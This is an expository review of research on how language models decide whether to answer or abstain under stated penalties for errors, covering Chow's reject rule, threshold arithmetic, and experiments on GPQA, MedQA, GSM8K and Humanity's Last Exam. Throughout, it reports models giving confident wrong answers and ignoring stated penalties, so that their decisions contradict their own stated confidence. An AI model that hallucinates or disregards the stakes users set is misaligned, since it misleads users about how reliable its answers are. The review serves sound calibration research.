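# Whether language models abstain more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rises

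## What a rising penalty for errors should do to answering

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know". When asked for an obscure birthday or the meaning of an unfamiliar acronym, models often give a confident, plausible but false answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination. The harm depends on the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast an invented acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A useful model would guess freely in the first case and abstain in the second, and one simple way to help it do so is to tell it the penalty for a wrong answer.

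A researcher can test whether models respond to that information. The researcher asks the model a set of questions, tells it that it may say "I don't know", and states a scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a loss of L points for a wrong answer. The researcher then raises L and asks the same questions again. The abstention rate is the share of questions on which the model abstains, and coverage is the share it answers.

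Experiments of this kind, most of them from 2025 and 2026, have given conflicting results. Interpreting them requires some simple arithmetic to work out what a model would do as the penalty L rises if it decided whether to answer based on its chance of being right.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose the model has an answer in mind, and the answer has probability p of being correct. Answering earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

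p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when this expression is above 0, which means p(1 + L) > L, or

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The threshold t is the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The penalty that produces a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t).

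At L = 0 the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Most tests of language models work this way, counting correct answers and treating "I don't know" as a failure. A few penalize errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes a "net score" that Anthropic used in 2026, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the case L = 1, where guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

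Some experiments award r points for a correct answer instead of 1. The expected score becomes pr − (1 − p)L, and the threshold becomes t = L/(r + L), which depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward. With a penalty of 10 points, t is about 0.91 if the reward is 1 but about 0.09 if the reward is 100. A model that answers freely despite a large penalty may therefore be maximizing its expected score.

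### From Chow's reject rule to the prompt

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived it for pattern recognition, where a machine that sorts characters, for instance, can reject an unclear one and leave it to a person. The machine rejects a case if the probability of the most likely label falls below a threshold. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state this rule, cite both Chow's 1970 paper and an earlier one from 1957, and note that the relative penalties for error and rejection determine the best threshold.

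*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that grew out of this work, uses three costs: C_c for a correct prediction, C_r for a rejection and C_e for an error. Comparing expected costs as above, a prediction is worth making when p exceeds (C_e − C_r)/(C_e − C_c). With C_c = −1 (a point earned is a negative cost), C_r = 0 and C_e = L, the threshold is again L/(1 + L).

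Chow also worked out how many errors each extra rejection avoids. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the result, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, expressed as a chance of error (1 − t in the notation used here). As t rises, a model therefore gives up more correct answers for each error it avoids. If a model that already declines everything below t = 0.5 declines a hundred more questions right at the borderline, it avoids about 50 errors and gives up about 50 correct answers. At t = 0.9, declining a hundred borderline questions avoids only about 10 errors and gives up about 90 correct answers, a ratio of nine to one, which equals the penalty L.

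In Chow's setting an engineer picks the threshold and a program compares it with a computed probability, whereas a language model has to read the threshold and act on it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed stating a threshold in the questions of mainstream tests. Their sample instruction is to answer only if confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. They cite as precedents India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, all of which have penalized wrong answers and explained the grading in their instructions. They credit Wu and colleagues (2025) with stating a penalty in a prompt earlier.

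If the examiner subtracts points for wrong answers without stating the penalty beforehand, a model has to use one level of caution throughout, and no single level is best for every penalty. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust its caution, so the same model could get the highest score at every penalty.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggest confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but they misprint the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. The error would matter in an experiment because a penalty of 2 implies a threshold of two thirds. A model that was 70% sure would then score lower on average by following the instruction to abstain below 75% confidence than by answering. They also make an error in defining "behavioral calibration", their term for following this rule at every threshold. They write that the model should say "I don't know" where its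 chance of being correct is greater than the target, but they plainly mean less. They left open whether existing models are behaviorally calibrated.

### Three ways of stating the same rule

A reward for abstaining can express the same rule as a penalty for errors. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues score a correct answer 1, an abstention t and an error 0, and they found that four leading models abstained more as t rose. With t = 0.75, "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, while an answer earns one point with probability p, so answering is the better choice when p is above 0.75. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −L, so the best decision is the same on both scales. Kalai and colleagues preferred the reward because they thought its incentives were easier to understand.

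The third way is to leave out the points and state only the threshold, as in "abstain if you are less than 75% likely to be correct". Given only a penalty of 3, a model would have to convert it to a threshold of 0.75, and it could get that step wrong even if it judged its own knowledge correctly. Many prompts, including the 2025 wording, give both a threshold and a score, so a conversion error can't explain a wrong decision about whether to answer.

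### Five questions at three penalties

For example, suppose a model faces five questions, and its chances of answering them correctly are 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each entry below is the expected score from answering one question at one penalty.

| Chance of being correct | L = 1, t = 0.5 | L = 3, t = 0.75 | L = 9, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
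| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| Total, following the rule | 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Total, always answering | 0.90 | −3.20 | −15.50 |

A model that follows the rule answers three questions at the first penalty, two at the second and one at the third. Its expected total shrinks but stays positive. A model that always answers scores acceptably at L = 1 but very badly at L = 9, where its two worst questions alone lose it 12 points. Never answering earns 0 at every penalty, so a model that falls below this always-abstain score would have done better to abstain on every question.

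The choice of scale changes how bad a failure looks. If abstaining scores 0.9 and errors score 0, the rule scores 4.55 on these five questions, always abstaining scores 4.50, and always answering scores 2.95. The ranking is the same as in the last column of the table, but the gap between the rule and always answering shrinks from 16 points to 1.6. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which studies whether open models follow stated thresholds, reports both scales where the choice affects how a result is interpreted.

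### Why coverage cannot rise

The example generalizes if the model's probability of being correct on each question stays the same whatever threshold the prompt states. The model answers a question when that probability exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. Any probability above the higher of two thresholds is also above the lower one, so the model answers at the lower threshold every question it answers at the higher one.

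It follows that coverage can't rise as the threshold rises, so the abstention rate never falls. This is what a monotone response means here. Hellman and Raviv made the corresponding point about Chow's rule in 1970, noting that the rejection rate increases with the threshold. There can also be no reversal, in which the model declines a question at a lower threshold but answers it at a higher one. Ties don't change this, because a model that is exactly 75% sure may either answer or abstain at t = 0.75 but must abstain at 0.9.

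These predictions are useful because a researcher can check them without knowing the model's probabilities. Predicting how far coverage should fall is harder because the researcher must first estimate those probabilities. The fall equals the share of questions whose probabilities lie between the two thresholds.

The check on single questions is stricter than the check on coverage. Suppose the model in the example answers the questions at 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 when t = 0.5, and those at 0.95 and 0.4 when t = 0.75. Coverage drops from three questions to two, as it should. But the model declines the 0.4 question under the mild penalty and answers it under the harsh one, which no fixed probability can justify. A graph of abstention rates would not show this inconsistency, which Moon found on as many as 40% of the questions for one version of an open model.

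The proof depends on the assumption that stating a threshold doesn't change a model's beliefs, and Moon points out that it might. A model that works through problems before replying could check more carefully when the penalty for errors is higher, go from 45% sure to 95% sure, and reasonably answer a question at t = 0.9 that it had declined at t = 0.5. Chance can also produce reversals, since models often choose their words partly at random. If a model answers a question 60% of the time at the lower threshold and 50% of the time at the higher one, it is moving in the right direction, but a researcher who runs each prompt once will still see a reversal with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or one time in five. A few reversals are therefore weak evidence against a model, while a rise in coverage over hundreds of questions is much harder to attribute to chance.

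### What a monotone response leaves open

Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds t. With fixed beliefs, such a model must respond monotonically, but a model can easily respond monotonically without being threshold-compliant. All five policies below give a monotone response on the example questions, with no reversals, but only one is threshold-compliant.

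| Policy | Questions answered at t = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | Expected totals |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 3, 2, 1 | 1.70, 1.00, 0.50 |
| Act as if the threshold were half the stated one | 4, 4, 3 | 1.50, −1.00, −3.50 |
| Answer the right number of questions, but the least likely ones | 3, 2, 1 | −0.60, −3.60, −7.00 |
| Always answer | 5, 5, 5 | 0.90, −3.20, −15.50 |
| Never answer | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

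The second policy moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The third policy has exactly the same coverage as the rule but still loses points at every penalty. This is possible because coverage measures only how many questions a model answers, not which ones. The last policy is an extreme case of blanket refusal, which means abstaining on nearly every question, including those the model would get right.

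A model can also follow the rule and still lose points. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, stress that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only when the probabilities are exactly known. A model that estimates a 95% chance of being right on each of the five questions would answer all of them at every threshold in the example. At L = 9, its estimates imply an expected gain of 2.50 points, but with the real chances from the example it loses 15.50 on average. It complies perfectly by Moon's definition. The loss comes from its inaccurate estimates, which stating the penalty more clearly won't correct.

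Moon argues that compliance improves a model's score only if abstention is an available reply, the model applies the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it. A failure at any of these points can cause a bad score or an abstention rate that doesn't change as the penalty rises.

### When a flat response is rational

A flat response, meaning an abstention rate that barely changes as the stated penalty or threshold rises, can come from a model that ignores the penalty or from one that follows the rule. A model following the rule changes its decision on a question only if its probability of being correct lies between the old threshold and the new one, so its abstention rate should stay the same if no question falls in that range.

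Suppose a model's chances of being right on five questions were 0.97, 0.95, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Chow's rule would have it answer only the first two, whether t was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold each probability lies. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 then makes no difference to the decision. Someone who either knows a fact or has no idea can therefore reasonably answer the same questions across a wide range of penalties.

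A nearly flat abstention rate is weaker evidence of a fault when penalties are high, because the thresholds are then close together. Raising the penalty L from 1 to 9 moves the confidence threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9, but raising it from 9 to 99 moves t only from 0.9 to 0.99. The second increase should make a model withdraw only the answers it is between 90% and 99% sure of. An experiment that starts at a penalty of 9 may therefore find little change in abstention even if the model is responding correctly.

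So this explanation needs to be checked against the model's probabilities. In Moon's tests, the open model OLMo 3 7B Instruct abstained on about 97% of 500 questions at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. That would be consistent with the rule if the model estimated its chance of answering correctly at below 0.5 for almost every question. Such low estimates wouldn't be unreasonable, since the model got only 32% of the questions in that group right when Moon told it never to abstain.

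An average of 32% can still include many questions the model is likely to answer correctly. Across the 12 model versions in the main study, Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert its reply into a realistic probability. On average, this probability was above 0.5 for about 46% of the questions, above 0.75 for 17% and above 0.9 for 4%. About 42% of the questions therefore lay between the lowest threshold, 0.5, and the highest, 0.9. A model with accurate confidence estimates would have switched from answering to abstaining on all of them as the threshold rose.

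## The view that models ignore the stated penalty

The strongest evidence that models ignore the stated penalty comes from two studies that raised it as high as 100 points. With a penalty that large, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure it is right. Most of the models in both studies still answered nearly every question, including many they got wrong.

### Eleven models at penalties up to 100

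Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,319 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They ran each model on each set five times. The first run offered "I don't know" as a reply and didn't mention points. The other four added an instruction to maximize expected reward and a scoring rule with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100. These penalties put the threshold at 0.5, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.99, respectively.

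On MedQA, no model abstained at any penalty in about 70,000 replies. On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero. The exception was GPQA, where GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of questions (22) when the prompt didn't mention points and on 20.76% (93) at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.56% to 10.94% between the same two conditions.

A flat response can be rational if few of a model's probabilities lie between the thresholds, but a bound on how many questions a model should answer rules that out for MedQA. If a model answers only when its chance of being right is above t, more than a fraction t of its answers should be correct. The share of questions it answers therefore can't exceed its overall accuracy divided by t. The least accurate model on MedQA was wrong 36% of the time. At a penalty of 100, it should have answered at most 0.64/0.99, or about 65% of the questions, and declined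 at least 35%. The most accurate model, which was wrong 6% of the time, should have declined about 5%.

The bound is much weaker on GSM8K, where accuracy ran from 85% to 96%. A model that gets 96% of problems right has no clear reason to decline any until the penalty passes 24. Mohamadi and colleagues also overstate the losses on MedQA, writing that every model's expected score falls below zero from a penalty of 5. At that penalty, a model with a 6% error rate would still average 0.94 − 0.06 × 5 = 0.64 points per question, and its score would turn negative only at a penalty of about 16.

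The best model scored 74% on GPQA, and even a model that accurate should decline about a quarter of the questions at a penalty of 100. GPT-4o probably still answered too many questions, but it abstained four times as often when the prompt stated a large penalty. That increase is hard to reconcile with Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts can't override what training has instilled.

The bound assumes, however, that a model accurately estimates its chance of being right. A badly overconfident model can answer every question and still follow the rule. A researcher therefore also needs to know how confident the model was to tell whether it ignored the penalty or was overconfident.

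### Comparing decisions with stated confidence

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called RiskEval, in which a model reads a question and a scoring rule that sets a penalty between 0 and 100 for a wrong answer. The model then either replies "ABSTAIN" or gives an answer and its confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Wang and colleagues ran ten models on GSM8K, the Diamond subset of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions.

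They scored the decisions in several ways, which an example makes easier to follow. Suppose the penalty is 10, so the threshold is 10/11 (about 0.91), and a model answers a question while saying it is 50% sure.

- Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the one its own stated confidence calls for. This decision doesn't match, since 0.5 is below 0.91.
- Regret is the expected score the model gives up, judged by its own confidence. Answering is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 points and abstaining is worth 0, so the regret is 4.5. Normalized regret divides this by 1 + L, which is 11 here, and gives 0.41. That is also the distance between the confidence of 0.5 and the threshold of 0.91.
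- Normalized utility is the score the model really gets, divided by 1 + L. A wrong answer here gives −10/11, or −0.91, and a right one gives 1/11, or 0.09. Abstaining gives 0.

If a model answers every question, its normalized utility is its accuracy minus the threshold. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is about 0.91, so a model that gets a tenth of the questions right would score 0.10 − 0.91 = −0.81.

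Wang and colleagues found that abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. Confidence should stay steady, because a heavier penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. The steady confidence also rules out one explanation for the flat abstention rate, that models become more confident as the penalty rises.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, is the clearest case. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and more, its stated confidence averaged 0.51, but answering was worthwhile only with a confidence of at least 0.91. Its normalized utility was −0.69, which would be a loss of 7.6 points per question at a penalty of 10 and 69 points at a penalty of 100. If it had answered only when its stated confidence was high enough, its normalized utility would have been −0.004. Overconfidence can't explain a loss this large, because the model's stated confidence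 was, on average, too low to justify answering.

Even so, GPT-5-nano probably declined about a fifth of these questions. Its policy consistency on them was 0.19, and given its confidence, it should have abstained on nearly all of them, so most of the decisions that matched its confidence must have been abstentions. A fifth is more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that models "almost never abstain", but far less than the model's confidence warranted. On GPQA Diamond, the same model's policy consistency was 0.005, so it answered practically every question.

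### How much of the loss comes from ignoring the penalty

GPT-5-nano expressed an unusual amount of doubt. The table averages the results for all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Its last column shows the score the models would have got by applying the rule to their stated confidence.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized utility | Normalized utility if they had followed their confidence |
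|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.80 | 0.31 | −0.73 | −0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.87 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

If the models had acted on their stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, they would have avoided about three quarters of their average loss. The rest comes from confidence that was too high. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for instance, stated an average confidence of 0.85. It scored −0.78 and would still have scored −0.46 if it had acted on its stated confidence. Moon makes the general point that a negative score alone can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answers from one that decides badly, and here both problems are present.

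The improvement in the last column also does not show that the models' confidence was informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models would have scored below zero even if they had followed their confidence, so each would have done better by never answering. Most of the improvement comes from abstaining, and a program that ignored confidence and always abstained would have got it too. To show that confidence is informative, Wang and colleagues rely on a separate measure of how accuracy changes as the least confident answers are discarded. That measure stayed about the same as the penalty rose.

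On GSM8K, abstaining no more as the penalty rose barely lowered the models' scores. Nine of the ten models had a small positive score even at high penalties, and following their stated confidence would have changed no model's normalized utility by more than 0.02. It would have slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's utility, because that model's stated confidence averaged 81% but it was right more than nine times in ten. Its score on arithmetic therefore looks sensible, even though its abstention rate alone would suggest that it disregards a penalty of 100.

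Very high penalties on easy questions also require a nearly perfect answer key. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly averages 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 points at a penalty of 100, slightly worse than never answering. Mohamadi and colleagues print an example from GSM8K whose official answer may be wrong. In the problem, Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his salary then rose by 40% while hers "increased simultaneously". The task is to find their new total. At a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 called the problem ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as a wrong answer given despite recognized uncertainty. But if both salaries rose by 40%, Adrien earned $56,000 and Lylah $43,076.92, and the model's total is correct.

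The evidence that abstention rates stay flat as the penalty rises therefore comes mainly from the harder sets and MedQA, where the models made enough mistakes that a large penalty should have led them to abstain more.

### A fixed cutoff or no cutoff

Besides saying that the penalty has no effect, Wang and colleagues describe confidence and decisions as decoupled, meaning that models can report their uncertainty but don't use it in deciding whether to answer. Their results don't establish this, because they would also fit a model that answers whenever it is more than 30% sure, whatever the penalty. Such a model uses its confidence on every question, but its abstention rate doesn't change as the penalty rises, and its policy consistency falls sharply at high penalties, as Wang and colleagues observed.

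*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then faced the same questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for question difficulty. So a model may well use its confidence to decide when to abstain but keep the same cutoff when the penalty changes.

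Models also abstain more on harder questions, which is consistent with this view. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports on 31 models under a single scoring rule borrowed from school exams, with a penalty of 1/(n − 1) on a question with n options. The models rarely abstained on ARC (grade-school science) or MMLU (college subjects), but they abstained more on SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Under this rule the confidence threshold for answering is 1/n, the same as the chance of a blind guess being right, so a model can never expect to gain by abstaining. The extra abstentions on SuperGPQA were therefore a response to difficulty, not to the scoring rule. In the study by Mohamadi and colleagues, too, models abstained appreciably only on GPQA, the set with the lowest accuracy.

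### What the prompts asked for

The RiskEval prompt may itself have discouraged abstention. It describes the model as a careful expert test-taker, lists the points for each outcome, and then includes the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words". A model could reasonably interpret that as a request for an answer, with "ABSTAIN" as a last resort. Wang and colleagues also deliberately left the threshold out of the prompt, because they wanted to test whether models adjust their own decisions rather than whether they can follow a given cutoff. But this means that a model that works out the wrong threshold from the penalty looks the same as one that ignores the penalty.

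Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that addresses part of this objection. It instructs the model to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if it isn't confident enough, so as to avoid the penalty. Abstention, normalized regret and policy consistency all followed nearly the same course as before, so it's unlikely that the models had just overlooked the option to abstain or failed to recognize that they should use their confidence to decide. But the second prompt kept the request for a best answer and didn't specify how much confidence was enough at a given penalty.

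Mohamadi and colleagues' prompts don't ask for a best answer, and they state the goal of maximizing expected reward. Their models were still nearly as unresponsive, which suggests that RiskEval's wording isn't the main cause. But their wording has its own bias. On GSM8K, it offers abstention with the words "If you don't know the answer". A model that is 90% sure of its answer may not think this applies, even though it should abstain at a penalty of 25. Neither study stated a threshold, so the two studies can't establish that models would ignore an explicit one. When Kalai and colleagues stated a threshold, their four leading models abstained more as it rose.

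A third experiment, run under quite different conditions, also found that models' responses barely changed as the penalty rose, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. On questions it had consistently answered correctly in their original form, GPT-5-mini still picked a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest of the six models in this comparison, did so 46.8%, 45.5% and 46.4% of the time.

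A correct answer earned 4 points in this test, so the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of only 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33. A model should abstain at all three penalties if it gives every option a probability below 0.11, and answer at all three if it gives any option, even a wrong one, a probability above 0.33. Few decisions should change over such a narrow range, so a flat abstention rate is close to what the rule predicts. The wrong choices show that the models failed to detect that the correct answer was missing, which is a different fault from ignoring the penalty.

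### Which models, and how many questions

RiskEval used only 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 128 from GSM8K. With samples that small, chance can move an abstention rate near 5% by about 4 percentage points in either direction, so the test could miss a small response to the penalty, though not the large one that the rule calls for. Given its stated confidence, GPT-5-nano should have declined nearly every question on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, but it answered about four in five. Wang and colleagues also used the same questions at every penalty, so differences in difficulty can't have hidden the change. GPQA Diamond, which they used in full, gave a similar result.

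The choice of models is a bigger limitation. RiskEval tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Flash models, but no full-size OpenAI models or Google Pro models. Its newest model dates from December 2025. Mohamadi and colleagues included larger systems, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those are older still. The evidence that abstention stays flat as the penalty rises is therefore best for smaller and older models, and can't be assumed to hold for the strongest ones.

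Stated confidence is also an imperfect measure of a model's actual confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some internal estimate could match a model's decisions better. If GPT-5-nano's internal estimate were far above the 0.51 it reported on Humanity's Last Exam, its decisions to answer would be more consistent with its confidence than they look. It would also be badly overconfident, because it got most of those questions wrong, and that overconfidence would explain its flat abstention rate.

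### Training that rewards any answer over none

Both groups argue that models ignore the stated penalty because of how developers train and rank them. Mohamadi and colleagues give the fuller account. Much of a recent model's training on mathematics and similar subjects uses reinforcement learning with a simple reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing earns more on average than abstaining. Training on human preferences doesn't correct this, they argue, because it treats declining to answer as unhelpful.

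The effect builds up over many training steps. In a common method called GRPO, the model produces a group of replies to the same question, and training makes each reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a correct reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, and that out of eight replies two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so the correct replies become more likely, while the wrong ones and the abstention become less likely by the same measure, since each is 0.25 below the average. If the model can't solve the question and none of the eight replies is correct, they all score 0, so the abstention is still treated no better than a wrong answer.

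Public tests also discourage abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four widely used tests, including GSM8K and MMLU, and finds that none gives credit for it. GSM8K also serves as training data for reinforcement learning, where a reply without the matching number gets no reward. A developer who wants a model to rank high therefore has little reason to teach it to abstain.

This explains well why models abstain so rarely, but less well why their abstention rate stays flat as the penalty rises. A model with a strong habit of answering could still answer somewhat less often at higher penalties. Explaining the flat rate requires the further assumption that training gave the model no practice in adjusting to a stated penalty. If the reward is the same whatever the penalty in the prompt, training does not reinforce adjusting to it. GPT-4o's behavior on GPQA suggests that some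 models learn to adjust anyway, perhaps as a by-product of learning to follow instructions in general.

The prompting results alone can't confirm the explanation, because neither group varied the training of the models it prompted. In a separate experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with different penalties for errors. The models trained with heavier penalties abstained more, as expected if the reward determines how willing a model is to answer.

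## The view that strong models respond, but by the wrong amount

In other experiments, models abstain more as the penalty rises. These models, mostly large commercial ones, still lose points because their abstention rates rise too little or start at the wrong level. On this view, strong models respond to the stated penalty by abstaining more, but their adjustment is imprecise.

Two measurements make this more precise. The slope is how much a model's abstention rate rises when the threshold t rises by a given amount. The offset at a given threshold is the model's abstention rate minus the rate it would have if it followed Chow's rule with accurate estimates of its chance of being right. If the rule calls for abstaining on 50% of questions at t = 0.9 and the model abstains on 30%, the offset is −20 percentage points, and the model answers too many questions. A positive offset means the model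 abstains too often and gives up answers that would have earned points on average.

A steady error in the cutoff is easier to correct than a flat response, because a user can offset it by changing the stated threshold, which has no effect when the response is flat. For example, if a model always acts as if the threshold were 0.15 lower than stated, a user who wants a cutoff of 0.75 can state 0.9. This works only for cutoffs up to 0.85, because a threshold above 1 makes no sense.

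### GPQA at six ratios of reward to penalty

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this kind, gave models multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, which always earned 0. It instructed the model to score as high as possible and to reply with the letter of an option, or with N to decline. The paper varied the reward as well as the penalty. Scoring 8 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one represents a task like brainstorming, where a good idea is worth a lot and a bad one does little harm. Scoring 1 and −8 represents a task like deciding on surgery.

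The offset is easy to measure when the penalty is small relative to the reward, because each question has four options. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, and ratios of 4 to −1 and 8 to −1 put the threshold for answering at 0.2 and 0.11, so a model should answer every question at those ratios, even when it has no idea. At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues included a rule under which a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point. Answering can't gain anything under that rule, so a model should decline every question it isn't certain of.

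The table shows the share of the 448 GPQA questions that each model declined, as reported in the conference submission of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. The "Rule" column gives the share to decline under Chow's rule.

| Points for right, wrong | Threshold t | Rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 8, −1 | 0.11 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
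| 4, −1 | 0.20 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 1, −4 | 0.80 | at least 29–37% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 1, −8 | 0.89 | at least 36–43% | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 0, −1 | 1 | 100% | 7% | 42% | 6% |

The minimum rates at 0.80 and 0.89 come from the same bound on coverage used for MedQA, accuracy divided by t. When the prompt mentioned no points and offered no way to decline, GPT-4o got about 50% of the questions right, Gemini 1.5 Pro 55% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57%. The true minimums are probably higher, since a model reaches the bound only if it sorts its questions as well as possible.

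All three models declined more often under the harshest rule than under the mildest, but Wu and colleagues report that they still answer too much when the penalty for errors is high and decline too much when it is low. A model that declined 5% of the questions whatever the rule would show both faults too, declining 5 points too often under the mildest rule and 95 points too rarely under the harshest. Both faults can result from a decline rate that rises too little with the penalty or doesn't rise at all, so finding them doesn't prove that a model responds to the penalty.

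The slopes are better evidence, and they differ greatly by model. Between thresholds of 0.11 and 0.89, Claude's abstention rate rose by 16 percentage points, where following the rule required a rise of at least 36. GPT-4o's rose by 3 points and Gemini's by 2, where the rule required about 40. Those two curves are nearly flat, so the case for a real response in this experiment depends on Claude, and even Claude answered 58% of the questions when the prompt offered no reward for a correct answer.

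The two errors also affected scores by very different amounts. Wu and colleagues divided each model's total by the maximum possible, so a perfect score is 1 and declining every question earns 0. Averaged over six models (these three and a smaller one from each developer), the score on GPQA was −3.47 at a ratio of 1 to −8, where models answered too often. At 4 to −1, where they declined too often, being told the points and given the option to decline lowered the average only from 0.346 to 0.341.

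### How the models decided

The models' written reasoning suggests why they adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* examined 100 replies and found that the model calculated an expected score in only four, each time correctly. In the other 96, it weighed the stakes without calculating one. In one reply, the model put its confidence at 0.95, with 1 point to gain and 8 to lose, and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so the model should have answered.

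This kind of reasoning can raise the abstention rate as the penalty grows, because a bigger number sounds more alarming, but it can't set the cutoff at 0.8 for one penalty and 0.89 for another. It can also make a model too cautious or too willing to answer on a single question. The model was too cautious in this reply, even though the models as a group answered far too often at the same ratio.

The effect also depended on how the rule was worded. The researchers wrote three versions of each prompt. At 1 to −8 on GPQA, telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rule and letting it decline improved its score by 0.73 with one version (from −2.90 to −2.17) but by only 0.15 with another (from −2.94 to −2.79). Claude's 22% abstention rate at this ratio may therefore partly reflect the prompt's wording.

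*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* also reports instability near the implied threshold, but its main results don't measure it. The six ratios are poorly suited to measuring it because none puts the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows only one change in the wrong direction, a fall in Gemini's rate from 5% to 4% as the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The difference is about four questions, which chance could easily produce.

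On the other two question sets, the response was smaller still. Wu and colleagues used the same 1,273 medical questions from MedQA on which the models tested by Mohamadi and colleagues never abstained. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the six models' average score rose from −0.619 to −0.573 when the prompt stated the rule and allowed refusals. Replacing a wrong answer with a refusal adds 8 points to a model's total, so the average gain is equivalent to replacing about seven wrong answers, and GPT-4o's gain to replacing about two. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether models respond, but their MedQA results look similar.

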